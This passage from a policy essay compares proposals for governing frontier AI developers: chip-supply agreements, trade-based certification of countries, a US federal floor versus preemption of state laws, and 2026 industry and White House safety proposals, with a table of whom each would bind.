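Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less compute. Countries without approved rules, such as the Gulf states, might resent it as an unfair division of the world. The plan also works only if frontier models still need huge concentrations of chips. It would also have to cover remote users. Otherwise, a developer in an excluded country could rent chips in an approved one, as Chinese developers have done in South-East Asia.

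A larger difficulty is that the United States is both an indispensable supplier and the home of most frontier developers. Other members could hardly withhold chips from it without its cooperation. The United States would be the country best able to enforce the scheme and to demand an exemption from it, as with the global minimum tax.

### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme that relies more on trade. An international body would certify countries that enforced agreed standards for civilian AI, rather than certifying individual developers. Members would ban imports of goods that contained AI from uncertified countries or were made with it. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

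Certifying a country gives its government a reason to supervise every developer there, because one careless company could make all the country's exporters lose their foreign customers. Port inspections put similar pressure on ship registries. A trade ban could also put pressure on a country that makes its own chips. China could eventually do without imported chips, but it would still want to sell cars and electronics abroad.

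The main problem is that customs officers cannot easily tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a product such as a car. Members could instead restrict all imports of certain goods from uncertified countries, but this would hurt many companies that have nothing to do with AI and would invite retaliation. A trade ban would also do little to stop a developer that gives its weights away, unless its government restrained it to protect other exports.

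Both schemes offer the most to countries that cannot impose rules alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets. If Britain joined a club that controlled chips or trade, it would share in both kinds of leverage.

### A federal floor under state laws

The United States faces a smaller version of the same problem, because some states regulate AI developers and others do not. A federal law could set a minimum standard in every state, but its effect would depend heavily on whether it also overrode stricter state laws (preemption).

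Suppose federal law requires two outside safety tests before a developer releases a model, and California requires three. If the federal law is a floor, developers that do business in California must run three tests, and others must run two. If it is also a ceiling, two are enough everywhere. If Congress overrides state laws without setting its own requirement, developers don't have to run any. The House of Representatives voted for something close to this in May 2025, when it passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban did not become law.

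A federal floor removes the gain from moving to a state with no rules, as Congress's minimum standards did for child labour. A federal ceiling also removes that gain, by making every state's rules equally light. Supporters of preemption point to the cost of following many different state laws. This is a reasonable concern for small companies but a weaker one for frontier developers, which can afford the lawyers.

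Amodei's second essay says that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still face lawsuits over harm they cause carelessly. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would allow more preemption on subjects such as deepfakes and labelling AI content.

A federal bill whose summary describes a minimum standard can still block stricter state rules if its preemption clause is broad. It can also set the minimum too low. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft.

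### Whom the 2026 proposals would bind

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development. The proposals that followed cover very different groups.

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps, each covering more developers than the last. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Second, frontier developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei says some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to check compliance.

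At the end of September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for binding rules. An Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The column quotes Amodei's reason for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

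Only developers that American law can reach would have to wait, so the wait could shrink the American lead. Suppose an American developer produces a new generation every 120 days, and a foreign rival working at the same speed is 180 days, or one and a half generations, behind. If the law adds a full 75 days to each American generation, the rival catches up in about 15 months. The rival would take longer if chip controls slowed it or if it relied on copying the American models, and the delay would set the American developer back less if it could do other useful work while it waited.

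On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They present the limits in *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to keep people in control. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggest measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, and say shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

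Like OpenAI's 2025 warning about China, that reason rests on the assumption that a developer or country that holds back alone will lose ground. The company now concludes instead that the others should hold back too.

The OpenAI limits apply to what a model can do, wherever its developer trains or sells it, so a developer could not escape them by moving its headquarters, chips or customers. But they would bind only the parties that agreed to them. Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences of breaking the rules.

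| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who could stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Anthropic, by its own choice | Every other developer |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | All other developers, and any signatory that changes its mind |
| Amodei's federal legislation | Frontier developers within reach of American law | Foreign developers that can do without American customers and suppliers |
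| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers that agree | Developers that refuse |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Countries that need imported chips | Countries that make their own, and perhaps the United States |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Countries that want to trade with members | Countries that can do without that trade |

Of the proposals made in 2026, only Amodei's legislation would compel an unwilling competitor to comply, and it has little support in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones, but the suspicion of capture is a better reason to examine the bill's details than to prefer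 a voluntary accord, which signatories can abandon as soon as a competitor pulls ahead.
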